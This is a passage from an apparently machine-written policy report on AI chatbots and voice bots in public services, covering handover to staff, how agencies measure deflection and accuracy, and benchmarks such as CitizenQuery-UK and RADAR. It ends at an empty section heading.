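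TIGTA called the data unreliable. The reports showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the software allows three, and 22,628 more resolution codes than chats. The 54% figure is therefore rough. It covers the staffed chats that followed the chatbot, not the chatbot's own answers, but it still suggests that reaching an employee often did not resolve the issue.

People who finished with the chatbot alone got a two-question survey, then a message thanking them and saying the IRS was collecting their answers to improve the service. IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. The IRS agreed to all nine of TIGTA's recommendations.

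### What to count instead

Measuring deflection makes an assistant look more successful than it is, because people who give up count as successes. According to MeriTalk, Social Security said in July 2025 that self-service or callbacks, the two main ways to avoid a hold queue, served 90% of the calls it handled. That figure includes both callers who got the right answer in a minute and callers who waited an hour for staff to call back.

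The IRS's old "level of service" was roughly the share of callers seeking an employee who reached one. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), by an independent office within the IRS, describes a newer version that adds calls completed by a voice bot to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. If 100 people want an employee and 60 reach one, the level of service is 60%. If a bot also completes 50 other calls, the newer version rises to 110 out of 150, or 73%, although callers who want an employee are no more likely to reach one.

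The Taxpayer Advocate Service asked the IRS to measure whether taxpayers solved their problem on first contact. The IRS replied that it had replaced its level of service measure with an "Assistor Service Rate" in January 2026, according to the Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*. Elsewhere, the Service describes an IRS research measure, first touch resolution, that counts a call or visit as a success if the taxpayer does not call or visit again within 90 days.

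That is much better than deflection, though it also counts a person who gives up as a success. An agency could add a short survey of everyone who used the assistant, and check whether people who asked about a benefit later applied for it. For the new mother whom GOV.UK Chat misled about Child Benefit, only the check on applications would be likely to find the problem, because she thinks she has her answer and so neither rings again nor complains.

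### What happened when Norway hid its bot

Norway's welfare administration, NAV, launched its scripted chatbot Frida in 2018 to reduce phone calls and to transfer people to staff when they needed it. *Chatboten Frida og utvikling i kanalbruk hos Nav* (McVey, 2025) tests whether Frida reduced contact with staff. NAV showed Frida's icon across its website from late September 2020 until the end of June 2022, then hid it and left links to the chatbot on a few pages. If Frida had been saving staff work, contact with staff should have risen after NAV hid the icon.

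For each channel, such as phone or chat, McVey fitted this equation to the monthly number of enquiries, *Y*:

*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*P* + *e*

*T* is the number of months since the start of the series. *D* is 0 while the icon was visible and 1 afterwards, and *P* is the number of months since NAV hid it. *b*₁ is the trend before NAV hid the icon, *b*₂ is any sudden jump when it did, and *b*₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. *e* is the variation the equation doesn't explain.

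Frida's visibility did not seem to affect the number of enquiries to staff, which fell from 4.6 million in 2021 to 4.4 million in 2022 and 4 million in 2024. McVey thinks this is probably because many people contact NAV about their own case, which Frida cannot discuss. Frida's users were also the least likely to say they got an answer, while people who phoned or chatted with staff were the most likely. Use of Frida was related to use of the website's search engine, which suggests that people used both for the same kind of question.

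The study has no comparison group, and people could still find Frida after the icon disappeared. Demand was also falling as the pandemic eased, although McVey ran a separate analysis of the end of restrictions to check for this. An assistant with access to people's files might reduce calls where Frida did not. But the result gives agencies reason to doubt that general answers will replace conversations about particular cases.

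### Six reasons to hand over

An agency can set its triggers for a handover by comparing the expected loss from handing over immediately with the expected loss from letting the assistant try first. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's next answer solves the problem, *h* the harm if it fails, and *s* the cost of a conversation with staff. The expected loss is *s* for an immediate handover and (1 − *p*)(*h* + *s*) if the assistant tries first, because a failure does harm and the person still needs staff. So the agency should hand over immediately if (1 − *p*)*h* is greater than *ps*.

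For example, if a conversation with staff costs $10 and the assistant has an 80% chance of success, the agency should hand over when a failure would do more than $40 of harm. If the chance of success is 40%, the threshold falls to about $7. No agency will know these values exactly, so a good trigger is a sign that the assistant's chance of success is low or that a failure would do a lot of harm.

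**A request for a person.** The caller often knows something about *p* that the agency does not. She may have already read the website, or know that her case is unusual, as McGing did. The assistant can ask what the call is about to route it to the right team, but it should connect her even if she doesn't answer. Finnish law already gives people a right to contact a person, though not immediately.

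In one of AARP's test calls, the caller asked how to estimate a benefit, was referred to the website, asked again and got the same answer. A repeated question is good evidence that the first answer failed. After two failures on the same point, the assistant should probably offer to connect the person with staff without waiting to be asked. It should also never treat silence as proof that it has solved the problem.

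**Distress.** A person in distress may explain a problem badly and suffer more from a wrong answer, so *p* falls and *h* rises. The Philadelphia lawyer told AARP that many of her clients with mental health or cognitive problems need a trained person to help them work out what to say. Software will miss people who are desperate but polite, so in any conversation about lost income or housing, the assistant should say early on that staff are available. Medical emergencies and callers who speak of suicide need separate, faster procedures.

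An assistant that cannot change decisions should hand over to a person when someone disputes one, because it has almost no chance of settling the complaint. It can explain how to appeal and the deadline for doing so, but an official has to check the decision for mistakes.

The assistant should hand over to a person when the user has a deadline soon. People can usually recover from a bad answer if they have time to ask again. NAV takes an average of 1.5 working days to answer written questions, so someone with a deadline tomorrow needs the phone or a live chat. The assistant can only identify these cases if it asks about dates.

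An assistant sometimes can't see the facts it needs. If a woman asks why her payment stopped and the assistant cannot open her file, *p* is zero. The gap is less obvious when a general answer sounds complete. In a lecture at the University of Oslo, Verne (2022) shows an exchange in which the chatbot Frida asks a mother about her work, and she clicks a button for students. Frida replies that she may not have a right to parental benefit, but does not tell her that as a student she may qualify for a lump-sum grant.

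An assistant should offer to connect a person with staff before it discourages her from making a claim. If it wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply and so may never learn of the mistake. She will discover the opposite mistake when she applies.

### A handover that works

Staff who take over a conversation need a copy of it and the ability to act on it. In the tax service's chats, the options people picked at the start determined whether they could later prove their identity. Someone who picked the wrong options could wait for an employee and then learn that the employee was not allowed to discuss the person's account.

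In March 2025, the IRS began testing a fix that lets an employee send a link during the chat. A taxpayer without an online account may need 15 to 20 minutes to create one, so the chatbot now warns people beforehand that they will need an account, which saves some of them a wasted wait.

Staff can also improve the handover triggers, since they see which answers sent people to them. *Developing human/AI interactions for chat-based customer services* describes research at a Norwegian public service organisation that treated these interactions as teamwork between staff and bot. *Reconfiguring human-AI collaboration* reports that a Scandinavian welfare agency's bot, Selma, grew from a communication channel into something that coordinates with citizens and staff.

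The agency should give an honest estimate of the wait, including the wait for a callback. Social Security tells callers how long they are likely to spend on hold, but gives no estimate to those who accept a callback. It also cancels any callbacks that staff have not made by the end of the day. A caller who stays near her phone all afternoon may lose her place without knowing it. The agency could text her an expected time, tell her if the call will be late, and put her first in the queue the next day if staff have not called by closing.

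Outside office hours, an assistant can still take a message. According to Nav's *Contact us* page, its assistant Frida is open 24 hours a day, and people can ask it for an adviser between 9 am and 3 pm on weekdays. Someone who arrives at midnight knows when to return, and can also send a question through Nav's written service at any hour. It would be better if the assistant sent the question to that service itself and gave the person a dated and timed copy.

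At the IRS, a taxpayer could pass from a bot to an employee and then to another bot. In 2023 and 2024, employees ended more than 81,000 chats by telling the taxpayer to call the collection line. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS says that its collection numbers go through bots first.

### Would the queues come back?

The main objection to easy handover, and a serious one, is that it would recreate the queues the assistant was supposed to reduce. If one in five callers handled by Social Security's automation in fiscal 2025 had reached a person instead, staff would have had 7 million more calls, an increase of about a fifth. People with urgent problems would then have waited behind people asking about an office's opening hours.

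Supporters of automation reply that an assistant that handles easy questions frees staff for hard ones. NAV's figures are consistent with this. Conversations grew longer as enquiries fell, and McVey suggests that the remaining enquiries were more complex. But McVey attributes the fall mainly to better online services and changes at the contact centre, to which Frida may have contributed.

The answer also depends on what the agency does with the time it saves. NAV's plan for its contact centre said that moving enquiries to automated channels could let it cut staff, while Frida's stated purpose was to free staff to help the people who needed them most. An agency cannot use the same saved time for both. The Social Security Administration's figures show that its permanent full-time staff fell by 15%, from 56,645 to 48,430, although field-office staff fell by only 5%. Its *Annual Performance Report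 FYs 2025–2027* makes serving more phone customers through self-service an official goal.

Critics quoted in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) say the agency has moved its bottlenecks without solving its staffing problems. Bisignano rejects this and points out that no field offices have closed. Employees who answer the national line do not serve visitors that day. Managers told the auditors they had found no major problems in field offices as a result, but the auditors did not check this.

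Making staff hard to reach also creates work. The National Taxpayer Advocate points out that people whose problems aren't solved call again, write letters or look for help elsewhere. Nobody has published a figure for how many of Social Security's 94 million calls were repeat attempts, so it is impossible to say how much the agency added to its own queue.

NAV's live chat offers a little evidence that giving people access to staff need not create overwhelming demand. The average wait is 4 minutes, compared with 7 for the phone, and most users say they get an answer, yet far fewer people use the chat than call or write. McVey found this surprising. People may prefer the phone, or they may not find the chat, which they can reach only through Frida.

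An agency could settle much of this with an experiment. It would randomly offer some callers a person at the start and others only after one or two failed answers, then compare how long each group waited and how many had to contact the agency again within 90 days. Until someone does this, the six triggers are a reasonable compromise, because they leave routine questions to the assistant and give priority to people whom another wrong answer would seriously harm.

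### People who cannot get past the machine

Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, needed to give Social Security her new bank details. AARP reports that she rang her local office and the national line repeatedly without reaching anyone, and never got the callback she requested. The website did not recognise her middle initial and locked her out. Her payments had stopped, and the nearest office that could help was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. She got her money only after a senator's office intervened.

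She relied on the phone and the website as alternatives to each other. An agency that tests each channel separately may never notice the people for whom they all fail. The National Taxpayer Advocate lists older people, rural residents, people on low incomes and those with limited English as especially dependent on the phone. An agency will also struggle to reach these people with an online survey about its bot.

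An assistant can be an obstacle for people with disabilities. NAV hid the icon for its chatbot, Frida, partly because demand had fallen and partly because it had to fix accessibility problems, although one of the bot's original aims was to help people with weak digital skills. A voice bot may fail callers whose speech is unclear after a stroke, and a chat window may fail people who cannot type. These people should be able to reach someone who could help without having to get through the assistant first. Fugletveit and Lofthus studied how NAV's users experienced the move to digital services, and their title, *‘You Become Very Powerless in This System, the Digital System’*, describes one such experience.

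Language creates a similar barrier. The IRS chatbot let people type questions in English, but the Spanish version offered only a menu. Spanish speakers whose problem was not on the menu had no way to describe it. But even the English version failed to recognise or adequately answer 44 of the 53 terms the auditors typed, and it sometimes replied with computer code. The IRS has asked its vendor to let Spanish speakers type questions too, but TIGTA (2026) lists the recommendation as open.

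## How accurate are the answers, and compared with what?

People who cannot reach a person depend on the assistant's answers being right. The British government puts the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat at 90%. Whether that is good depends on what counted as accurate and on how often alternatives, such as call centres or commercial chatbots, give people the right answer.

### The GOV.UK Chat pilots

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version of the chatbot 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked it 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app. They got the app through Apple's system for trying unreleased software, so they all had Apple devices and were probably more comfortable with new technology than most people.

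Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. GDS credits the increase to its data scientists and to better underlying models. Subject experts and automated tools rated an answer accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so an answer that dealt with half of a question failed. GDS says the inaccurate answers were often incomplete in this way.

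The team reviewed 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot and the answers to 1,338 questions from the app. These samples are large enough to estimate overall accuracy. If 90% of 1,338 randomly chosen answers were accurate, the true rate would probably be within two percentage points of that. But GDS does not say which sample produced the 90% figure, or how many of the ratings came from software. The figure presumably excludes the 12% of questions within the chatbot's remit that it did not answer.

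The Government Digital Service (GDS) treats factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate criteria internally but combines them in its published figure. A false or missing deadline could make the new mother claim late, but she has a chance of finding a missing one if she opens the link. GDS also checks facts against GOV.UK, so an answer that repeats an outdated page would count as accurate.

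In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. GDS lists only 45 survey responses for the app study, so these percentages appear to represent 33 and 29 people. Even with a random sample of 45, the margin of error would be about 13 or 14 points either way. A more serious problem is that only 7% of the people who had access responded, and those who gave up on the chatbot early may have been less likely to do so.

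### How often are staff right?

Canada has unusually good evidence on how accurately government staff answer questions. Between February and May 2025, government auditors made 167 calls to the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), the national tax authority, and asked general questions. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, reports that staff accurately answered only 17% of the questions about individual taxes. They accurately answered about 54% of the questions about business taxes and about 56% of those about benefits.

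The auditors also listened to a representative sample of 153 recorded calls from the public, and here staff did much better.

| Accurate answers (complete answers in brackets) | Individual taxes | Benefits | Business taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' own calls, general questions | 17% (17%) | 56% (33%) | 54% (31%) |
| Recorded calls, general questions | 50% (38%) | 89% (89%) | 80% (80%) |
| Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account | 93% (86%) | 98% (90%) | 71% (61%) |

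In its briefing for a parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings but pointed out that 167 calls is a small sample. It is, but that cannot explain the 17% score. If about a third of the calls concerned individual taxes, staff who were really right even a third of the time would very rarely score that low by chance.

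The Canada Revenue Agency's own *Continuous service improvement at the CRA* reports staff accuracy of 92% over 164,616 evaluations. For general questions, it reports 94%, whereas the auditors found 17% to 56%.

Lenient marking explains some of the gap. The auditors rechecked a sample of the agency's evaluations. The agency had rated all the business tax calls in the sample accurate and complete, while the auditors rated 90% of them accurate and 50% complete. In one call, the evaluator had assessed only one answer and marked the call accurate, missing that the other answers were wrong.

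But rechecking never lowered the accuracy figure by more than ten points, so the choice of questions probably affects it more. The auditors may have asked harder questions than the public usually does. The recorded calls are consistent with this, but only about a fifth of the agency's calls are general, so each figure in the table's middle row may be based on about ten calls.

The choice of questions also affects any comparison with an assistant. Canadians who call about their own tax accounts usually get a right answer, while GOV.UK Chat could not answer such questions. On general questions, a good assistant may well do better than staff. But we can't conclude from the 90% and 17% figures that GOV.UK Chat is more accurate than Canadian tax officials, because the rules, the questions and the marking were all different.

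Staff can also help only the people who reach them. The CRA received more than 32 million calls in the 2024–25 fiscal year, but just over 10 million reached an agent, so for many callers the alternative to a chatbot's answer was no answer that day.

### Charlie and its successor

The auditors also put six questions, two from each area, to Charlie, the CRA's scripted chatbot. It answered two accurately. Publicly available AI tools, which the auditors scored as a group, answered five accurately.

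Six questions are enough to show that a bot makes mistakes, but too few to measure how often. A bot that is right half the time would get two or fewer out of six in about 34% of tests, and one that is right two thirds of the time would do so in about 10%. The 95% confidence interval for Charlie's true accuracy runs from about 4% to 78%, and the one for the AI tools from about 36% to almost 100%. If Charlie and the other tools were equally good, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time. Writing Charlie's result as 33%, beside the 17% for staff, makes it look much more certain than it is.

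The CRA has since introduced a generative AI chatbot. In October 2025 it drew on 6,000 of the agency's web pages, and the agency planned to extend it to more than 18,000 by early November. The chatbot answered over 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that it answered more than 657,000 between 23 February and 30 April 2026.

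Nobody seems to know how many of those answers were right. Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025), a repost of a National Post story, reports that the new version scored about 90% in tests before release. The agency said it would have to review all the transcripts to tell how accurate the chatbot was in use.

That is not a good reason for having no figure. A random sample of 1,000 answers would measure accuracy to within about two percentage points. The Canada Revenue Agency already uses trained evaluators and a standard checklist to review over 100,000 recordings of its staff a year (*Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season*, 2026). It could have some of those evaluators read chat transcripts.

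There is little outside evidence on the new chatbot. *Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?*, a brief summary of a press test, reports that the tax expert Joseph Devaney found one plainly wrong answer in nine conversations, and that the bot struggled with vague questions. Nine conversations are hardly more informative than the six questions put to Charlie.

Unlike the CRA, the Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) ran three trials of AI Answers, an assistant that covers Canadian federal websites, and had experts evaluate the answers to about 30% of the 7,851 questions people asked. Accuracy was 94% in the first trial, 95% in the second and 96.7% in the third.

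In the second trial, however, only 80.5% of the answers were "golden", meaning fully correct and useful. The same answers score 95% or 80.5%, depending on the definition. GDS counts incomplete answers as inaccurate, so GOV.UK Chat's 90% could be a better result than AI Answers' 95%.

The evaluators also found faults in the official pages. The department responsible for employment insurance found outdated instructions for submitting forms. An assistant that repeated those instructions would have misled people even though its answer matched the official page.

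### What one average hides

Suppose 80% of the questions people ask an assistant are simple, and it gets 95% of them right. The other 20% are complicated, and it gets 70% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The agency can then truthfully advertise a 10% error rate, even though people with complicated questions have a 30% chance of getting a wrong answer.

These numbers are invented, but real error rates vary with the question. In the Canadian calls, staff accuracy differed greatly by subject. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that a British tax charity's tests suggest GOV.UK Chat's accuracy on tax may be limited. In the third trial of AI Answers, follow-up questions were 2% more likely to get an answer with an error, and people with complicated cases probably ask more follow-up questions.

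Accuracy can also differ by language. In the third trial, AI Answers was 96.9% accurate in English and 96.1% in French, Canada's two official languages. In the first trial, it was less accurate in the 19 other languages people used, which made up 8.4% of the questions. The team improved the translation and search, and in the second trial the scores for other languages were similar to those for English and French. But that finding rests on 94 answers in 22 languages, or about four per language, so the assistant could have failed badly in one of them without anybody noticing.

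An assistant's mistakes are also distributed differently from staff mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people ask about the same deadline. If staff get it right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, about 1,000 people hear the wrong date. An assistant that has the date wrong may give it to nearly all 10,000. Over many subjects, the assistant and the staff could be equally accurate on average, but the assistant's errors would fall mostly on people who needed the rules it had wrong. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, reports that incorrect chatbot answers could lead American taxpayers to file incorrect returns. If a chatbot gave many taxpayers the same wrong answer, thousands of returns could contain the same error.

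Asking an assistant again helps less than asking a second official. If two officials each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, and when they disagree, the caller knows that something needs checking. An assistant that has misread a rule will probably misread it the second time, and the repetition may make the wrong answer more convincing.

This contrast has limits. Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, which is why GDS includes consistency among its criteria. Officials also learn from the same training and reference materials, and a score as low as 17% suggests that many shared the same misunderstandings. Their errors may become more alike if they begin to rely on AI. According to CJME, a CRA assistant commissioner told members of parliament that the agency was looking at AI tools to help staff give complete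 and accurate answers.

An agency can correct an AI assistant's mistake for everyone at once, whereas correcting a mistake that staff make may require retraining thousands of people. But somebody must first notice the mistake, which is hard for the people who receive wrong answers because they did not know the rule when they asked.

User feedback is a poor substitute for checking whether answers are correct. Over the three trials of AI Answers, accuracy rose from 94% to 96.7% while positive feedback fell from 88% to 77% and then 65%. An agency that relied on the feedback would have thought its assistant was getting worse. The Canada.ca Experience Office notes that the last trial covered more complex topics. People may also have disliked correct answers that were unwelcome or didn't help with their problem.

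App users asked GOV.UK Chat about 15,000 questions between its quiet release in March 2026 and its official launch in May. At 90% accuracy, roughly 1,500 of the answers would have been flawed. The CRA's chatbot gave 1.5 million answers in the spring and summer of 2025. If it was also 90% accurate in use, about 150,000 of them were flawed. Many of the flawed answers would have done no harm, because the missing detail did not apply or the person checked the link.

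Staff make mistakes on this scale too. They answered about 10.4 million calls to the CRA in 2024–25, of which about a fifth, or 2 million, were general enquiries. If each of these calls raised one question, the agency's own accuracy figure of 94% would mean around 120,000 wrong answers. If staff were only as accurate as they were on the auditors' benefit questions, the subject they handled best, the number would be about 900,000. A large number of flawed answers is therefore not enough to show that an agency should withdraw its assistant, but it does show that the agency needs to know which answers are wrong and whom they affect.

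### Tests that measure more than accuracy

The City of Amsterdam built a test of language models for Dutch public bodies. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) evaluates more than 30 models on factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. The researchers chose these measures after consulting nine experts from the city's staff, who thought it acceptable for a model to fail to answer as long as it was honest about its limits.

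Factuality and honesty therefore have separate scores. To measure honesty, the team used 530 Dutch prompts that a model should not simply answer, for instance because the question rests on a false premise or leaves out necessary information. Language models generated the prompts from examples, and the team checked, filtered and corrected them by hand. The honesty score is the proportion of prompts for which the model acknowledged the problem. An agency that chose its model by factuality alone would have picked OpenAI's GPT-5, which had the highest factuality score, 0.76, but the lowest honesty score, 0.14. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty.

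An assistant built on GPT-5 would not necessarily behave so badly. Samson and colleagues tested the models without retrieved documents or an agency's instructions, and turned their reasoning down as far as possible. The factuality questions were mostly about general knowledge and came from English tests machine-translated into Dutch. GPT-5 is also no longer current. The benchmark can help an agency draw up a shortlist, as Samson and colleagues recommend, but the agency still needs to test the finished assistant on questions about its own services.

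*RADAR*, a World Bank study (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), examines what commercial chatbots tell people about public services in 166 countries. This is a useful comparison for an agency, because many people will ask ChatGPT or Claude if the agency has no assistant of its own. The researchers tested four models with short conversations about 20 services, such as renewing a driving licence or contesting a tax assessment. Answers received up to three points for each of verifiability, specificity and depth, and up to one for being open about their limits.

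The team scored whether each answer cited official sources that supported it, but not whether it was accurate. Scoring accuracy would have required the correct answers for 20 services in 166 countries, or 3,320 combinations. An answer can therefore score well by citing an outdated official page, while a correct answer without a source scores badly. Benchmarks that cover a single country, such as CitizenQuery, can do more to check the facts.

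*RADAR* also tested whether AI agents could find the official service for obtaining a birth certificate and reach its login page. In every country, the average score for this task was lower than the score for answering questions, though the two scales differ, so the size of the gap means little. Agencies should separately test assistants that act for people, because an assistant that explains a form well may not be able to fill it in.

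Answers about a country scored higher when its main administrative language was better represented on the web, even though the researchers asked every question in English. An agency that works in a less common language may therefore start with a model that performs worse on questions about its services. Samson and colleagues warn that performance in English does not reliably carry over to other languages.

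Both studies used language models as judges, as GDS and the Canada.ca Experience Office do for some of their scoring. *RADAR* found that two models judging the same answer came within one point of each other on a ten-point scale only 48% of the time, and that one consistently scored about 1.4 points higher. Yet they ranked the countries almost identically (a correlation of 0.96). AI judges may therefore be good enough for checking whether a new version is better than the last. They are less suitable for deciding whether a particular answer about a benefit was right, so experts should regularly mark some of the same answers.

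### What an agency should measure and publish

Before launch, an agency should collect real questions from its phone lines and website, including complicated ones, and have experts write the correct answers. It should put the same questions to the assistant, its own staff and a widely used commercial chatbot. The experts should mark the answers without knowing where each came from. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a public-service assistant on a useful scale. GDS says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than popular AI assistants on questions about government, but gives no figures.

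The agency should record false answers, incomplete answers and unanswered questions separately. It should also record how much harm each error could do, because a wrong office address and a wrong appeal deadline count equally in an accuracy score. It should set a minimum score for each subject before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to settle for whatever the assistant achieved.

Each subject and language needs a large enough sample of its own. For an accuracy rate *p* and a random sample of *n* answers, the margin of error is approximately

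2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 90% of answers are correct, a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, and a sample of 100 gives about 6. An agency that reviews 1,000 answers spread evenly across ten subjects can therefore estimate the assistant's overall accuracy fairly well and identify a subject in which it does very badly, but it can't distinguish 88% from 92% in any one subject. A random sample will contain hardly any questions in languages that few people use, so the agency will have to write extra test questions in those languages.

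After launch, experts should mark a fresh random sample of answers every month, because real users ask vaguer questions than testers do, and rules, web pages and models change. The agency should also repeat its original test whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

The agency should publish the results as counts. For example, it could say, "We checked 1,000 answers in March: 900 were correct and complete, 70 left out something important and 30 contained a false statement." This is easier to understand than "90% accuracy" and more informative. Samson and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked for Amsterdam, and even those with technical training struggled to say what a benchmark score meant in practice. The agency should give the same breakdown for each main subject and language, alongside the equivalent figures for its staff. The CRA already publishes accuracy figures for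 staff, but its account of the chatbot's 2026 tax season gives only the numbers of sessions and questions.

An agency should publish its serious errors and what it did about them. The Canadian auditors found that when the CRA's evaluators identified wrong information in a call, the CRA did not correct it with the caller. An agency that uses an assistant can search its logs for similar answers and see how many people received them. It can then send a correction to users who were signed in, and post one on the relevant page for those it cannot identify.

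## How should the assistant show what it does not know?

The new mother cannot tell from an average accuracy of 90% across thousands of answers whether the one she received is flawed. The assistant can help by showing what it does not know. It also needs to explain why it does not know, because what she should do next depends on what is missing.

### Four gaps and how to respond

Sometimes the official guidance does not cover the question. If someone asks whether regular gifts from a relative abroad affect a benefit, and no official page mentions such gifts, the assistant should say that it found no guidance on them and not answer. If it instead works out an answer from similar rules, the person cannot tell that answer from one taken from an official page.

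Some questions are ambiguous. "How much maternity money do I get?" could refer to Statutory Maternity Pay, which comes from an employer, or to Maternity Allowance, which the government pays to many people who do not qualify for Statutory Maternity Pay. The assistant should ask which applies, but only through a question the user can answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), which tests how models choose between answering, asking and abstaining, instructs them to ask only if users can settle the matter "without needing to know the factual answer themselves". By that standard, the assistant could ask whether the user has an employer, but not whether she qualifies for Statutory Maternity Pay, since that may be what she wants to find out. If a question has only two likely meanings, a short answer to each may be quicker. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions,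 accepts that as a proper response to ambiguity.

Some questions are clear, but the answer depends on facts about the person. The Sure Start Maternity Grant, for example, is not available in Scotland. The assistant can state the condition ("You can't get this grant if you live in Scotland") or ask where the person lives. Stating the condition is better when the fact is private, because people can then see what applies to them without revealing anything, but asking is better when a single fact that isn't sensitive changes the whole answer. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, reports that the model Qwen3-32B told a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines what return it must file and when.

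Finally, the guidance may be out of date. An assistant can rarely detect this, because an old page reads much like a new one, but it can put a date beside each source. The most useful date is when somebody last checked the page against the current rules, since the last edit may have only corrected a spelling.

### Models that almost never decline

In February 2026, the Open Data Institute released CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark of how language models answer questions about British public services. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write questions and expected answers from them, imitating the way people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit. This produced 22,066 questions from imaginary people of different ages, incomes and regions. The team tested seven models on 7,355 questions and four ChatGPT models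 on a sample of 500.

A small classifier first flagged abstentions, which included refusals, admissions of ignorance and replies that only disputed the question's premise, but not answers with a disclaimer. Another model then split each remaining answer into claims and checked them against the facts in the expected answer.

Suppose the expected answer contains 8 facts, and a model makes 10 claims, of which the expected answer supports 6. The model's precision is 6/10 and its recall is 6/8. The factuality score, called F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two:

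2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The length measure is the number of claims minus the number of expected facts, here +2. These are the results when the models saw no example answers first:

| Model | Abstained | Mean factuality | Median factuality | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.38% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
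| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.22% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 11.8 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 1.37% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 6.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.40% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 8.5 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.60% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.20% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.20% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.0 |

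The classifier mistook about one in 150 valid answers for an abstention, so only Kimi K2's rate is clearly above the classifier's error rate. The 0.2% rates for ChatGPT 5.2 and o3 each represent a single question.

Most answers were good, but every model's mean is well below its median, which suggests a minority were very bad. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, generated the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order. Anyone who believed this could have spent money on a needless court case.

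Every question came from a page that answers it, so a perfect model would never have declined to answer. The problem is that the models hardly ever declined even when they were wrong. The benchmark also doesn't test how they would handle a question that GOV.UK does not cover.

Majithia and colleagues designed the score to penalise long answers, but the penalty is weak because repeating a correct fact counts as another supported claim. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 0.87 with almost 17 claims too many. If each supported claim had matched a different fact, a score like that would require an expected answer of about 55 facts, but the expected answers average only 499 characters, which is too short for that many. Unless the judging model was too lenient, much of the extra text must have repeated or subdivided the same facts.

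Asking for shorter answers may not solve the problem. When the team showed the models three example answers, six models wrote less, and five of those six became less accurate.

All 11 models tested now have newer successors. The test also left out the search of official pages that an assistant like GOV.UK Chat depends on. A model that has to work from retrieved documents may detect a gap more easily, because it can check whether the documents contain the answer.

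### A vetted archive or the open web

A study from Iceland supports this. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a planned assistant for Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but editorially independent service that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland was preparing for a referendum in August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the EU.

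The team generated 287 questions and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice, once using only an archive of about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved, and once searching the open web. Five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, made 551 evaluations of 449 answers.

The reviewers judged that 91.5% of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of the archive answers. But 87% of the archive answers that fell short said that the archive did not have enough information. This counted as a failure on the scoring form, although it is what a public body should want. When the archive answers did address the question, they were about as accurate as the web answers (89% and 85%, not a significant difference), and more of them were fit to publish with minor edits (87% against 72%).

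The web offered wider coverage but weaker sources. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined (35%), usually as untrustworthy and often because it was a partisan outlet or an opinion piece. Answers with a flagged source read about as well as the others, so the public would have had little warning. Giving the model a list of trusted sites did not help much, raising the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%.

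An answer with a flagged source was not necessarily wrong, and most answers had only one reviewer. The 35% also can't be fairly compared with the figure for the archive, because reviewers could flag archive articles only as outdated, which they did in 16 of 262 answers. The archive's articles date from 2011 to 2013, so they can explain how membership talks work but not what the present government proposes. Showing the articles' dates would let readers take their age into account.

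The archive version may also have warned too often. Its warning about insufficient information appeared in 70% of its answers, which implies that roughly half of the answers that did address the question carried it too. Some of those answers may have been partial, making the warning fair. But people who see it on most answers will struggle to tell which ones have a serious gap.

### Asking before answering

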